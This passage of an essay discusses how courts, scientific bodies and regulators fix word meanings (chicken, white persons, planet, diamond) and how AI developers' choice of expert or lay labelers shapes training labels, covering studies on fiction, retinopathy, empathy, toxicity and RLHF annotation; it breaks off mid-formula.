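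The buyer called three witnesses to show that the poultry trade used the narrower meaning. One, who bought for Swiss cooperatives, said he would take "chicken" to mean a broiler, but in his own orders he wrote "broiler" when he wanted one. Another, whose employer had supplied the disputed birds, said that stewing hens weren't chickens, but when the exporter requested "chickens," he had asked whether it wanted "fowl or frying chickens." The third, from a company that published market reports, said the trade meant broilers and fryers. On the other side, a processing plant operator testified that chicken is "everything except a goose, a duck, and a turkey," and two more witnesses supported the broad meaning.

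Friendly gave little weight to people's opinions about the word if they didn't rely on them in their own business. Even proof of a trade usage might not have been enough, because the exporter was new to the poultry business. New York law bound a newcomer to a trade's usage only if the newcomer knew of it or if the usage was so widely known that a court could infer that knowledge.

Other evidence favored the exporter:

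- The contract called for government-inspected, Grade A birds, and the Department of Agriculture's regulations listed stewing chicken as a class of chicken.
- According to the exporter's representative, the buyer's go-between had said that "any kind of chickens" would do. He had also confirmed that the order meant *Huhn*, a German word that covers both broilers and stewing hens.
- The buyer had offered 33 cents a pound for the heavier birds at a time when broilers of that size cost 35 to 37 cents. An exporter who supplied broilers would have lost money.

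Friendly ruled that the buyer, as the party suing, had to prove that the contract used "chicken" in the narrower sense and had failed to do so. He did not rule that the word covers stewing hens in general. If the exporter had sued instead, perhaps for an unpaid bill, it might have had to prove the broader sense on the same evidence. A court can use the burden of proof to decide a case without claiming that a word had a definite meaning all along. A developer could likewise choose a default answer for cases in which the evidence leaves a question's meaning open.

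The ruling also limits how far the person who chose the words can decide what they mean. Friendly saw no need to decide what the buyer had privately intended. The exporter's belief that stewing hens would satisfy the contract mattered only because it matched a meaning that "chicken" already had for other people. Someone who asks an AI a question may also have a private meaning in mind, and the AI can follow it only if the wording or the circumstances reveal it.

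### Whether the audience decides

In all these rulings except the unexplained whale verdict, judges went by how the text's intended readers would understand its words. A tariff is written for the community, a patent for engineers, and a contract for its parties. The text's purpose usually supports the same choice, since people can't follow a rule or keep a bargain that uses words in a sense they don't know.

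However, a judge who applies the rule that meaning follows the audience must first decide who the audience is. Importers and customs officers read tariffs much more closely than other people do, and Lacombe could have called them the audience. *Hedden v. Richard* comes close to doing so by giving priority to a trade's usage. The rule therefore leaves a judge some freedom to choose whose usage decides the meaning by choosing how to describe the readers.

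Two citizenship cases show how much harm a judge can do while following the rule. US law had allowed "free white persons" to become citizens since 1790, and in 1870 Congress extended this to people of African birth or descent. Takao Ozawa was born in Japan but had lived in the United States for 20 years, attended high school and university in California, and spoke English at home. Justice George Sutherland conceded in the US Supreme Court's *Ozawa v. United States* (1922) that Ozawa was well qualified by character and education. He rejected skin color as a test because many people then classed as white were darker than many who weren't. He held that a "white person" was someone of what is "popularly known as the Caucasian race," and that Ozawa was not. He added that "numerous scientific authorities" supported the lower courts that had reached the same conclusion.

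Three months later, in *United States v. Bhagat Singh Thind* (1923), the US Supreme Court ruled on the case of Thind, who was born in Punjab and whom a court in Oregon had made a citizen. His lawyer cited ethnologists who classed the people of northern India as Caucasian, which would have made Thind eligible for citizenship if "white" meant Caucasian. Sutherland replied that "white persons" were words of common speech and that judges should read them according to "the understanding of the common man." He added that the scientists disagreed among themselves, since one counted four races, another five and another 29. The Court held that Thind was not white.

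Formally, *Thind* applies the same rule as *Nix*, and the two rulings on race are more consistent than they may seem, because *Ozawa* had already relied on the popular sense of "Caucasian." But Sutherland welcomed scientific support when it favored exclusion and dismissed it when it favored inclusion. He heard no evidence about how ordinary people used the word and relied on "familiar observation and knowledge." He was also vague about whose ordinary usage counted. He appealed to the people whom lawmakers in 1790 "knew as white," mainly immigrants from the British Isles and northwestern Europe, but also accepted later arrivals from southern and eastern Europe because Americans had come to regard them as akin.

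Following the ethnologists would have helped Thind, but their classifications were poor science, so the case doesn't support deferring to experts either. A more basic problem is that the law most affected applicants like Ozawa and Thind, but the court relied on the understanding of the "common man", who in Sutherland's account was a white American. Ball suggests that changing the meaning of such words may require the consent of the people they describe, which would at least have given the applicants a say. Asking whom a text is for helps predict what a court will do, but its writers may have left out the people it affects most.

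### Twelve planets, then eight

Scientific bodies also define words deliberately, and the best-known recent example is "planet." After 1992 astronomers found many bodies orbiting beyond Neptune, and Pluto seemed to belong with them. In 2003 they discovered one that appeared to be larger than Pluto. IMCCE's *Planet*, an entry in a French astronomy institute's encyclopedia, explains that it was hard to see why Pluto should count as a planet if this body didn't.

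On August 16, 2006, the International Astronomical Union (IAU) published a draft definition that would have given the solar system 12 planets: the eight larger ones, the asteroid Ceres, and three "plutons," a new category with Pluto as its model (IAU 2006). The draft reflected a physical conception of a planet as a body massive enough for its own gravity to make it round. Some members objected, and the union amended the proposal. Before the vote, IAU president Ron Ekers described the rules for proposing resolutions as an "open democratic process" (IAU 2006).

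On August 24, about 400 members voted on the new version. As the IAU (2006) announced, a planet must now meet three conditions:

- It orbits the Sun.
- It has enough mass for its gravity to make it nearly round.
- It has "cleared the neighbourhood around its orbit."

Pluto fails the last condition, which left eight planets. The number had fallen from a proposed 12 in just over a week, although nobody had discovered anything new about the bodies concerned. LaPorte's claim that scientists often decide what a word covers fits this case unusually well, because the choice of which property should matter, unlike Pluto's mass, could sensibly be put to a vote.

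Ekers (2006), in *IAU Planet Definition Committee*, acknowledged that the union's naming decisions mainly affect professional astronomers and that no law can enforce them. Landes and Reuter found that the public has only partly followed the union's definition of a planet.

Some planetary scientists haven't followed it either. In *The Reclassification of Asteroids from Planets to Non-Planets* (2019), Philip Metzger and three colleagues examined how astronomers had used "planet" over two centuries. They argued that scientists stopped calling asteroids planets in the 1950s because of what they had learned about how asteroids formed and what they were like, not because asteroids share their orbits. They found hardly any precedent for requiring a planet to have cleared its orbit. In *Moons Are Planets* (2022), Metzger and a larger group argued that planetary scientists still find it useful to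 apply "planet" to any large round body with complex geology, including Pluto and some moons. They traced the habit of excluding moons partly to astrology and popular almanacs.

Several of these researchers work on Pluto and so have an interest in the outcome. A count of published uses also favors whichever specialists write the most about a body's geology, while researchers who study how orbits evolve have good reasons to separate bodies that dominate their orbits from those that don't. But Metzger and colleagues show that a profession's official definition can differ from the way many of its members use the word in their work. A developer who sets G to "astronomers" would have to choose between the resolution and the working usage, and an AI that follows the resolution would misread some papers in planetary geology.

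### When a diamond needs another word

The US Federal Trade Commission had a different purpose when it revised its definition of a diamond. It polices deceptive selling, so it cares less about what a stone is than about what a buyer will believe. Its *Guides for the Jewelry, Precious Metals, and Pewter Industries* (2018), which took effect on August 16, 2018, dropped the word "natural" from the definition. This brought the definition closer to the chemist's, but sellers still have to disclose that a laboratory-grown stone isn't mined. Because of that requirement, a columnist in National Jeweler thought people had made too much of the change.

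The rules about other words follow the same logic. Sellers may not call a laboratory-grown diamond "real," "genuine" or "natural," according to a summary by the Jewelers Vigilance Committee, a trade group that advises on compliance. The agency also considers it deceptive for a seller to use "synthetic" to suggest that a competitor's laboratory-grown stone is "not an actual diamond," in words quoted by National Jeweler. Both rules guard against false beliefs, since buyers are likely to take "real diamond" to mean a mined stone and "not an actual diamond" to mean glass or some other imitation.

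The FTC also wants sellers to qualify the term "cultured diamond." According to the International Gem Society, research suggests that consumers think a cultured diamond is a natural product. The FTC thus relies on physical and chemical tests to decide whether a stone may count as a diamond, and on buyers' understanding to decide which words a seller must add.

The International Organization for Standardization chose the opposite definition in ISO 18323, its 2015 standard for the diamond trade. Under that standard, "diamond" without a qualifier means a natural stone, and sellers of man-made stones must add a term such as "synthetic" or "laboratory-grown." The two bodies disagree about what a diamond is but give sellers much the same instruction. Disputes about what a word covers may matter less when speakers can add a qualifier that everyone understands.

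Grading laboratories have recently begun to treat mined and laboratory-grown stones differently without denying that both are diamonds. In 2025 the Gemological Institute of America, the best-known grader, stopped giving laboratory-grown diamonds the detailed color and clarity grades it uses for mined ones. It now describes those that qualify as "premium" or "standard." The institute explained that nearly all the laboratory-grown stones it saw fell within a narrow range of color and clarity, so the finer scale, which it had developed to sort natural stones by rarity, was of little use for them. This reason concerns the purpose of grading and doesn't depend on how "diamond" is defined. The change also benefits dealers in mined stones by making the two products look less alike in grading reports.

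### Surveys and chatbots as witnesses

Judges who follow ordinary meaning still mostly do what Gray did, relying on their own sense of the language with help from dictionaries. Some also search large collections of text to see how people commonly use a word. In *Testing Ordinary Meaning* (2020), the legal scholar Kevin Tobia tested both aids. Some participants used their own understanding of the word "vehicle" to judge whether things such as a bicycle or an airplane are vehicles, while others used a dictionary definition or information about common usage.

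Neither definitions nor usage data reliably led people to the answers that others gave from their own understanding, and the two often disagreed. Definitions tended to make a category too broad, because many odd cases meet the conditions they state. In *Nix*, the importers' dictionary definition of fruit as whatever contains the seed would also have included cucumbers and peas. Usage data tended to make a category too narrow, because people mostly write about typical cases. Even if people hardly ever write of a canoe as a vehicle, they may still consider it one.

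Surveys avoid these problems by asking people directly, but people may not want the words in a law to be read in their ordinary sense. In *Ordinary Meaning and Ordinary People* (2023), Tobia, Brian Slocum and Victoria Nourse found that people often take words in a law to have technical legal meanings. If ordinary speakers have authority over a law's meaning because they are its audience, and they expect lawyers to define its terms, then respecting that authority sometimes means using the lawyers' definitions.

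Some judges have turned to language models as a quicker way to learn how people use words. In *Snell v. United Specialty Insurance Company* (2024), one question was whether a landscaper's installation of a ground-level trampoline counted as "landscaping" under his insurance policy. The appeal court decided the case on another ground, but Judge Kevin Newsom wrote separately to report that he had asked chatbots. He argued that because models are trained on vast amounts of ordinary writing, they might help judges find ordinary meaning, though he didn't propose letting models decide cases. Later that year, in *United States v. Deleon*, he asked three chatbots ten times each what it means to "physically restrain" someone. The answers varied in wording but agreed in substance, and he compared the variation to the way people differ when they explain a word.

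Repeating a question shows how much a model's answers vary by chance, but a judge also needs to know whether rewording the question would change the answer. In *Not Ready for the Bench* (2025), Abhishek Purushothama and three colleagues found that changing a question's format could lead a model to a very different conclusion, and that models' judgments correlated only weakly to moderately with people's. The legal scholar Jonathan Choi likewise found in 2025 that models' legal interpretations depended heavily on how he phrased the prompt. A lawyer can therefore try several phrasings and show the court the answer that most helps the client.

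Newer models have since overtaken the ones used in those experiments and may well give more consistent answers. But a consistent answer could still reflect the wrong group's usage, since models are trained on text from both botanists and cooks. Some changes of wording should also change the answer. Gray's question was whether tomatoes, "considered as provisions," were fruit or vegetables. Without those three words, the question is different, and a good model might reasonably give the botanical answer.

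## Studies that give the same items to expert and lay labelers

AI developers mostly learn how people use words by collecting labels. They ask people whether a comment is toxic, a photograph shows disease or a story is well written. The group that supplies the labels is called a labeler pool. When two pools label different items, their labels may differ because the items do. Several research teams have ruled out this explanation by giving the same items to experts and laypeople.

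### Readers of imitation fiction

In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) had 28 writers, most of them from leading US graduate writing programs, imitate 50 celebrated authors in excerpts of up to 450 words. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini models from 2024, since replaced by much stronger ones, wrote excerpts from the same instructions. Readers then saw a human excerpt beside an AI excerpt, without knowing which was which, and chose the better written one or the one closer to the author's style. The trained readers were the 28 writers, who didn't judge their own work, and the general readers were another 516 people with a college education. The two groups made 10,920 judgments in total.

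For writing quality, the odds ratio for choosing the AI excerpt was 0.13 among trained readers and 1.82 among general readers. A ratio below 1 means that readers favored the human excerpt. These numbers sound more extreme than the choices behind them, because the ratio compares the odds of choosing the AI excerpt with the odds of choosing the human one. If readers choose the AI excerpt with probability p, then

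odds ratio = [p / (1 − p)] ÷ [(1 − p) / p] = (p / (1 − p))²

Trained readers chose the AI excerpt about 27% of the time (an odds ratio of 0.13), compared with about 57% for general readers.

The models that wrote these excerpts had received only instructions and samples of each author's prose. Chakrabarty and colleagues also fine-tuned ChatGPT (trained it further) on the complete works of 30 of the authors, one author at a time. The table gives the odds ratios, with the share of choices that went to AI in parentheses.

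| Question | AI text | Trained readers | General readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which is better written? | Prompted | 0.13 (27%) | 1.82 (57%) |
| Which is better written? | Fine-tuned | 1.87 (58%) | 5.42 (70%) |
| Which is closer in style? | Prompted | 0.16 (29%) | 1.06 (51%) |
| Which is closer in style? | Fine-tuned | 8.16 (74%) | 16.65 (80%) |

After fine-tuning, both groups favored AI, and the gap between them on quality shrank from about 30 percentage points to 12. The remaining gap is statistically significant (p < 0.0001).

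Chakrabarty and colleagues think the trained readers reversed their preference because fine-tuning removed telltale features of AI prose. A detection program identified 97% of the prompted excerpts as AI-written but only 3% of the fine-tuned ones. Among the prompted excerpts, trained readers tended to reject those the program rated most likely to be AI-written, while general readers did not. But measurable features of style, chiefly clichés, explained only about 16% of this effect, so most of what put the trained readers off remains unidentified.

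The groups also differed in how far their members agreed with one another. Kappa, a common measure of agreement, corrects for the agreement that chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

For the quality of prompted excerpts, kappa was 0.41 among trained readers and 0.08 among general readers. Given how often each group chose AI, two trained readers would agree about a pair roughly 77% of the time and two general readers only about 55%. After fine-tuning, kappa for quality was 0.67 among trained readers and 0.12 among general readers. For style, it went from 0.58 to 0.54 among trained readers and from 0.10 to 0.26 among general readers. Chakrabarty and colleagues had expected general readers to agree less because their tastes are more diverse, but inattentive readers would also produce a low kappa. Asking people to judge some pairs twice,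 as Marti and colleagues did in their study of animals and politicians, would help separate the two explanations.

### How a pool's makeup decides the winner

If a developer pools everyone's votes, the result may depend on how many people from each group took part. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, a companion study by Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026), reports each group's majority verdict separately. Three trained writers and five of 131 lay judges evaluated each pair of excerpts. In the 150 pairs with prompted AI text, the experts preferred the human excerpt 82.7% of the time and the lay judges 44.0%.

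Suppose that each verdict counts as a vote and that experts cast a share w of all votes. The share of votes for human writing is then

0.827w + 0.440(1 − w) = 0.440 + 0.387w

AI wins if this is less than one half:

0.440 + 0.387w < 0.5

w < 0.060 / 0.387 ≈ 0.155

AI writing wins only if experts cast fewer than about 16% of the votes. If each of the 28 experts and 131 lay judges had one vote, the experts would cast 17.6% of them, and human writing would win with 50.8%. Adding 22 lay judges who voted like the other lay judges would reverse the result, even if none of the original judges changed their votes.

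The 16% threshold applies to group verdicts, and a majority verdict usually exaggerates a group's leaning. The individual judgments in the larger study, converted from odds ratios as above, give a threshold of about 24%. Trained readers made up only 5% of that study's participants, so a poll giving each participant one vote would have favored AI.

After fine-tuning, the experts preferred AI in 62.2% of pairs and the lay judges in 68.9%, so the makeup of the pool no longer determines the winner. Chakrabarty and Dhillon found no significant difference between the groups. But they had only 90 pairs, so the 6.7-point gap has a margin of error of roughly 14 points either way, and their result is compatible with the 12-point gap in the larger study.

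### Three reasons two pools can disagree

A gap between experts and lay people shows that the choice of pool matters, but not which pool to choose. That depends on why they disagree, and there are at least three possible causes:

- **Missing knowledge.** One pool lacks facts that the other has, and the two would agree if both had them.
- **A different concept.** Both pools know the same facts but apply the word to different things.
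- **Different taste.** The pools agree about the facts and about what the word covers, but they like different things.

Only the first kind of gap is sure to disappear when everyone in G, the group of idealized judges, fully understands the world.

Statistics alone can't easily tell these causes apart. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, treat a label as a measurement with several sources of error:

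Yᵢⱼₜ = μⱼ + βⱼ + ρᵢ + σᵢⱼₜ

Here Yᵢⱼₜ is the label that person i gives item j on occasion t, and μⱼ is the item's true label. The item's difficulty contributes βⱼ, the person's stable tendencies contribute ρᵢ, and temporary lapses, such as from fatigue, contribute σᵢⱼₜ. Chew and colleagues also extend the model to tasks in which each person may have their own true label for an item, and they offer a test of whether shared or individual true labels fit the data better.

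Asking people to label the same item again can reveal lapses, but all three causes of a gap between expert and lay labelers can produce stable differences. In an example from Chew and colleagues, someone without medical knowledge twice rejects a true claim about vitamin D deficiency and bone fractures. A reader who dislikes long sentences might reject a long-winded story just as consistently. To find out which cause is responsible, researchers have to change something and see whether the gap closes.

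| Possible cause | What to change | Evidence that this is the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Missing knowledge | Give lay labelers the facts that the experts have, but not the experts' verdict | Lay labels move to match the experts' labels |
| A different concept | Give both pools the same facts and the same explicit definition | The gap closes, and it returns when each pool uses its own definition |
| Different taste | Have each pool describe the items and predict the other pool's choices, then make its own | The pools agree on the descriptions and predict each other well, but still choose differently |

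The first test has to withhold the verdict because many people will follow it, as many of Braisby's students did. Most published comparisons include only part of one of these tests, so they support some explanations but don't rule out the others.

### What eye doctors missed

The clearest evidence of missing knowledge comes from an older study of diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina caused by diabetes. Doctors grade the disease on a five-point scale from photographs of the eye. In *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards*, Krause, Gulshan and colleagues (2017) had three retina specialists grade 1,813 usable photographs separately and then discuss every disagreement until they reached a consensus. This consensus served as the reference label, which researchers treat as correct when they score other labels. Three ophthalmologists, eye doctors without the specialists'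 extra training in the retina, graded the same photographs.

The ophthalmologists' majority grade differed from the consensus on 193 photographs, and a retina specialist reviewed each case to find a likely reason. In 36%, the ophthalmologists had missed microaneurysms (tiny bulges in blood vessels). Another 20% involved artifacts, such as dust on the lens, that can look like signs of disease. In 16%, the two sides disagreed about whether a spot was a microaneurysm or a hemorrhage. Most of these are disagreements about what is in the photograph, and pointing out the missed bulge would presumably settle many of them.

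Specialist training explains less of the gap than one might expect. Working alone, each retina specialist caught between 74% and 82% of the cases of moderate or worse disease, and each ophthalmologist caught 75% or 76%. Even a majority vote of the specialists missed 12% of the cases they later found by discussing the photographs. The reference label therefore reflects long joint examination of the photographs at least as much as expertise.

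Some of the disagreements were about concepts. Krause and colleagues found that the specialists disagreed about where moderate disease ends and severe disease begins. They also used different rules for macular edema, a swelling near the center of the retina. Fatty deposits near the center counted as a sign of it, but some specialists accepted deposits up to twice as far away as the standard protocol allowed. A doctor could therefore see a deposit clearly and still give a different answer. During the discussions, the specialists reassessed these photographs by the standard rule, which comes close to the second test in the table.

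A later study, *Deep Learning vs. Human Graders for Classifying Severity Levels of Diabetic Retinopathy* (2018), made this kind of comparison in Thailand's national screening program. The regional graders were ophthalmologists, nurses and technicians, while pairs of retina specialists from Thailand, India and the United States supplied the reference labels. If the two specialists in a pair still disagreed after each had graded an image three times, a senior specialist decided. A developer who sees only the final label can't tell whether the specialists had disagreed about a lesion or about the boundary between two grades.

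### What practice changes

Practice is another way to supply missing knowledge. In *How Annotation Trains Annotators*, Markiewicz, Bajcar and colleagues (2026) studied 25 people who labeled AI-written dialogues in which someone tries to influence an adolescent. The experts were psychologists and communication specialists, and the non-experts were teachers, parents and adolescents. Everyone received the same definitions of 20 techniques, such as flattery, and attended the same kind of training session. Each person labeled 30 dialogues, then about 174 others, and then the first 30 again.

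All the groups came to feel more competent, and people worked faster. But over about four weeks of practice with shared definitions, agreement among the experts rose only from 0.383 to 0.405, on a scale similar to kappa, and agreement among the non-experts went from 0.290 to 0.286. The gap between the two widened slightly, but the overall change in agreement was not statistically significant. Markiewicz and colleagues measured agreement within each group rather than between the groups, so their figures don't show whether the non-experts' labels moved closer to the experts'.

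People also changed their own answers when they saw the same dialogues again, keeping on average only 65% of their labels for a technique. They were most consistent about techniques with clear outward signs, such as making a large request so that a smaller one seems reasonable, and least consistent about "liking," which they often replaced with a more specific technique. Some of these changes may be due to learning, but a developer who compares expert and lay labelers only once risks mistaking ordinary inconsistency for a difference between the two groups.

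### What counts as an empathic reply

People may also understand a concept differently even when they get the same instructions. For *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025) collected judgments on 200 conversations in which one person describes a problem and another offers support. Three experts, three language models and a varying number of crowdworkers (people who do small paid tasks online) answered 21 questions from four rating schemes. The questions included how far the supporter had dismissed the other person's emotions and how far the reply would make that person feel understood.

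The median kappa was 0.58 between pairs of experts. It was 0.33 between the experts' median rating and the crowdworkers' ratings according to the detailed results, though the paper's discussion gives 0.20. It was 0.60 between the experts and Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose prompt contained some worked examples that may have helped it match the experts' standard.

Crowdworkers gave higher average ratings than experts on 18 of the 21 questions. In one conversation, a supporter replied, "Yea, we all wish things were different." The experts considered this dismissive because it treated the person's trouble as something everyone experiences. One crowdworker agreed, but others thought it validated the person's emotions, encouraged the person to say more or showed understanding. In 48% of the conversations that experts found dismissive, at least one crowdworker found validation or understanding. No two experts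 ever disagreed in this way.

Kumar and colleagues suggest that crowdworkers gave supporters credit for meaning well, while experts judged what the supporters wrote. If so, the two groups had different concepts of an empathic reply. But the researchers also allow that the crowdworkers may have made less effort. The crowdworkers for one rating scheme, who had received an hour of training, matched the experts fairly well on whether a reply expressed warmth or concern (0.70) but less well on whether it explored the other person's feelings (0.51, compared with 0.74 to 0.84 between experts). If the crowdworkers had only been making random mistakes, averaging several of their ratings should have closed the gap, but it didn't.

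For one set of conversations, the people seeking support had also rated the replies. On six of the nine questions, the crowdworkers came closer to those ratings than the experts did, with a median kappa of 0.33 compared with 0.11. The questions were about how a reply would make a particular person feel, and that person presumably knows more about it than any expert. Kumar and colleagues warn that support-seekers and crowdworkers may both have inflated their ratings out of politeness, which would make their ratings agree more even if the crowdworkers had no real insight. Still, the result is a reason not to use expert ratings as the reference label for every question about empathy, because an expert can correctly judge that a reply follows the principles of good counseling and still misjudge whether it comforted anyone.

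### Taste in prose

Taste is the most natural explanation for the gap between expert and lay readers of fiction, but the reasons readers gave suggest that missing knowledge and disagreement about what "good writing" covers also contribute. According to Chakrabarty and Dhillon, lay judges mostly praised writing that "flows well" or was "easier to follow," while experts wrote more about the narrator's point of view, the imagery and how each served the piece. One lay judge complained that the sentences in an imitation of David Foster Wallace were "so unbearably long." Wallace was known for very long sentences, and a reader who learned this might think better of the imitation, which would point to missing knowledge. A reader who still disliked it could simply have different taste, or could hold that good writing has to be easy to read, which would be a disagreement about what the term covers.

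Experts don't always apply the standards they profess. One writer who had unknowingly preferred AI text later admitted in an interview to "looking primarily for just readability." If trained writers judge more quickly in an experiment than they would as editors, their labels may not reflect their considered concept of good writing.

Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno (2025), in *The Reader is the Metric*, tried to describe readers' tastes mathematically. They start from the idea that reader j's opinion of a text x depends on its measurable features, such as sentence length and variety of vocabulary, with a weight for each:

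Uⱼ(x) = Σ_f wⱼ_f · x_f

Here x_f is the amount of feature f in the text, and wⱼ_f is how much it matters to reader j. In practice, the researchers trained a more flexible statistical model to predict each reader's preferences and used the importance of each of 17 features in place of the weights. The 101 readers fell into two main clusters. Readers in one, mostly lay people, gave more weight to readability and richness of language. Readers in the other, mostly experts, cared more about the development of themes, rhetorical variety and changes of emotion.

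These profiles fit what Chakrabarty and Dhillon's judges wrote, but they are weaker evidence because the readers came from five earlier studies, and the experts and lay people answered different questions, mostly about different texts. Marco and colleagues added up each reader's ratings to get a single preference score. For 68 of the lay readers, that score included ratings of how readable and understandable a film synopsis was, while some of the experts had answered 14 yes-or-no questions based on a test of creativity. Counting readability toward the score makes those lay readers look as if they care about readability, whether or not they do. Giving both groups the same stories and questionnaire would show how much of the difference remains.

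### Comments about the people who label them

For some words, expertise may come from experience rather than training. In *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?*, Goyal, Rosen and colleagues (2022) collected labels for the same online comments from three pools of Americans: one identifying as African American, one as LGBTQ and one as neither. Many of the comments mentioned these groups. All the labelers were between 18 and 35 and had passed a screening test. The researchers left ambiguous examples involving the groups out of the test to avoid teaching labelers a correct answer. They found that a labeler's identity had a statistically significant effect on how they labeled comments related to identity.

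The difference could come from knowledge, since members of a group may recognize an insult that outsiders miss, or a friendly use of a word that outsiders take for an insult. If so, explaining the phrase to outsiders might remove the difference. But labelers could also be applying different concepts, because the definition of toxicity covers language "likely to make someone leave a discussion" without specifying who. One labeler may think of an average reader and another of a reader from the group that the comment attacks. Asking every pool of labelers about the same specified reader would test this explanation.

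Goyal and colleagues reviewed earlier work that compared amateurs with feminist and antiracist activists. Amateurs were more likely to "mislabel" content as racist or sexist, but calling their labels mistakes assumes that the activists' labels were correct. In other work, a classifier trained on expert labels flagged tweets resembling Black Americans' usage as sexist almost twice as often as those resembling white Americans' usage. An expert in a subject thus may not understand how the people in question talk.

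More recently, Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026), in *Who and What?*, reanalyzed four large collections of labels for hateful, toxic or offensive language. In two of the collections, no personal characteristic, such as age or gender, reliably predicted people's labels by itself once the analysis allowed for differences between individuals. The particular combination of labeler and text mattered more. In one collection, for example, hateful words affected older people's ratings more than younger people's. In another, there were signs that women rated comments with slurs about prostitution more severely than men did.

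These results are compatible with those of Goyal and colleagues, who chose comments for which identity was likely to matter. Maurer and colleagues also used a cautious method that discards small or uncertain effects, and they note that many items in such collections are never seen by a member of a minority group. Still, their results count against assuming that one member of a group can speak for it on every comment. In one collection, they found that the best predictor of people's labels was their attitude to the particular comment, such as whether the site should remove it, but this is less informative than it may seem because wanting to remove a comment is already close to calling it toxic.

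### Asking about facts or about rules

The same pool of labelers may give different labels if the question changes. Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023), in *Judging facts, judging norms*, invented a dress code, a school meal policy, a rule about dogs in apartment buildings and guidelines for online comments. Each of the four prohibited three features, such as high sugar content in a meal. For each, crowdworkers judged 2,000 photographs or comments, and 20 people judged each item in each version of the task.

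In the factual version, participants said whether each feature was present, without seeing the rule. The researchers counted an item as a violation for a participant who said any feature was present. In the other version, participants read the rule, said whether the item violated it and chose the features that justified their answer. The two procedures should logically give the same result, but the factual version produced more violations, by less than 8 percentage points on average for clothing and comments and by 15 to 20 points for meals and dogs. The difference was greatest for contested items. Among meals on which participants disagreed substantially, 63% received significantly different labels in the two versions.

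Participants who saw the rule had more context, so Balagopalan and colleagues ran a version of the missing-knowledge test in which they told another group the purpose of the factual questions, such as evaluating whether meals were "healthy and wholesome." The gap remained, and for meals and dogs this context did not significantly change the factual labels.

Part of the gap may be arithmetic. If participants mistakenly marked each feature as present 5% of the time, independently of the others, the share of blameless items that counted as violations would be

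1 − 0.95³ ≈ 14%.

That can't easily explain the whole result, because participants who judged violations also marked 11 of the 12 individual features less often. Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that people give others the benefit of the doubt when an answer could harm them. A mistake about whether a dog is "large" normally harms nobody, but under the rule an owner could lose the dog because of it. On this explanation, the same people call fewer dogs "large" when a penalty depends on it.

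Some comparisons between pools of labelers are hard to interpret because the pools answered different questions. If a company has lawyers decide whether posts break its rules and crowdworkers record whether the posts contain obscene language, the lawyers may look more lenient only because of the question they answered. To compare the pools fairly, the company would have to ask both pools both questions.

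### When different labels produce a different model

Different labels matter to developers mainly because they may lead to different AI systems, but several of these studies didn't test whether they do. The fiction researchers trained a model on novels rather than on their readers' choices. Kumar and colleagues compared existing models with human labelers, and Maurer and colleagues analyzed only the labels. Marco and colleagues built models of readers to describe their preferences, not to write better stories. But Goyal and colleagues trained a separate model on each pool's labels and compared the models' scores on several sets of comments.

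Krause and colleagues credit a small set of consensus grades with substantially improving their eye-disease model. They used these grades, which covered about 0.2% of the development images, to choose settings such as image resolution, and trained the model itself on ordinary grades. Measured against consensus grades, the model's accuracy score for moderate or worse disease rose from 0.942 to 0.986, where 1 is perfect. But the new model was also trained on more and sharper images and had a newer design, so the comparison doesn't show how much the better grades contributed.

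The practice study changed only the labels and found a small effect. Markiewicz and colleagues gave a language model up to 30 labeled dialogues as examples and scored how far the techniques it identified overlapped with those in the reference labels. The score was 0.521 with labels from before the practice and 0.536 with labels from after it. When they fine-tuned a smaller model instead, the later labels raised the score by 0.007. These gains may reflect consistency rather than accuracy. The same people supplied the reference labels after a session that cleared up misunderstandings from the first round, so the later examples were more likely to match them. Each dialogue's labels also combined the votes of two experts and three non-experts, so the gains don't show what expert practice alone contributes.

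Balagopalan and colleagues provide the strongest evidence that the choice of labels can change a model. They trained models of the same design on the same items, using either the factual labels or direct judgments of violations, and tested them against direct judgments of new items. The models trained on factual labels were less accurate and more likely to predict a violation where people saw none. Their average loss of accuracy was about as large as that from making 20% to 40% of the training labels random, or from discarding at least half the data. For online comments, switching to direct judgments improved accuracy by 5.5%, compared with 2.1% for switching to a larger model and keeping the factual labels.

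"Accuracy" here means agreement with crowdworkers who were asked about violations. Balagopalan and colleagues reasonably chose those labels as the reference because the models were supposed to judge violations. A developer who used the factual labels instead would probably have ranked the two models in the opposite order.

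## How AI developers choose and use their labelers

Developers rarely say whose concept of "helpful" or "harmful" they want a model to learn. But they have to decide whom to hire as labelers, what to ask them, which answers to reject and how to combine the rest, and each decision favors some people's use of these words over other people's.

*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) examines how developers chose and used labelers in well-known papers on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In the usual version of RLHF, labelers compare a language model's outputs, and developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict which outputs labelers prefer. The developers then train the language model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly.

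### Three roles for labelers

In what Coyne calls the extension model, labelers stand in for the designers, who lack the time to judge every case themselves. (The name has nothing to do with a word's extension.) If a designer disagrees with a labeler, the designer has no reason to defer to the labeler.

In the evidence model, a labeler's judgment gives the designers a reason to change their own beliefs. It may be evidence about a fact, such as whether a dose of medicine is safe, or about a community's views, such as whether people find a joke offensive.

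In the authority model, labelers resemble a small legislature. Their decision binds the designers because they represent the public, even if the question has no correct answer. Each role calls for different methods:

| Role | Whom to recruit | Example of a question | How to check the labels | How to combine them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People who judge as the designers would | "Which best fits company policy?" | Compare them with the designers' labels or with one another | Usually one verdict |
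| Evidence about facts | People with the relevant knowledge | "Given what you know, is this true?" | Compare them with one another | Usually one verdict |
| Evidence about community views | A representative sample, or people who know the community well | "Would most people find this offensive?" | Don't require agreement | Keep the share who gave each answer |
| Authority | A random, representative sample | "Should the system be able to produce this?" | Don't require agreement | Whatever is fair, perhaps majority rule |

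Coyne defends a single verdict on factual questions by appeal to Condorcet's jury theorem. Suppose an odd number n of people judge independently, and each is right with probability p. The majority is then right with probability

P = Σ C(n, k) · pᵏ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over every k greater than n/2,

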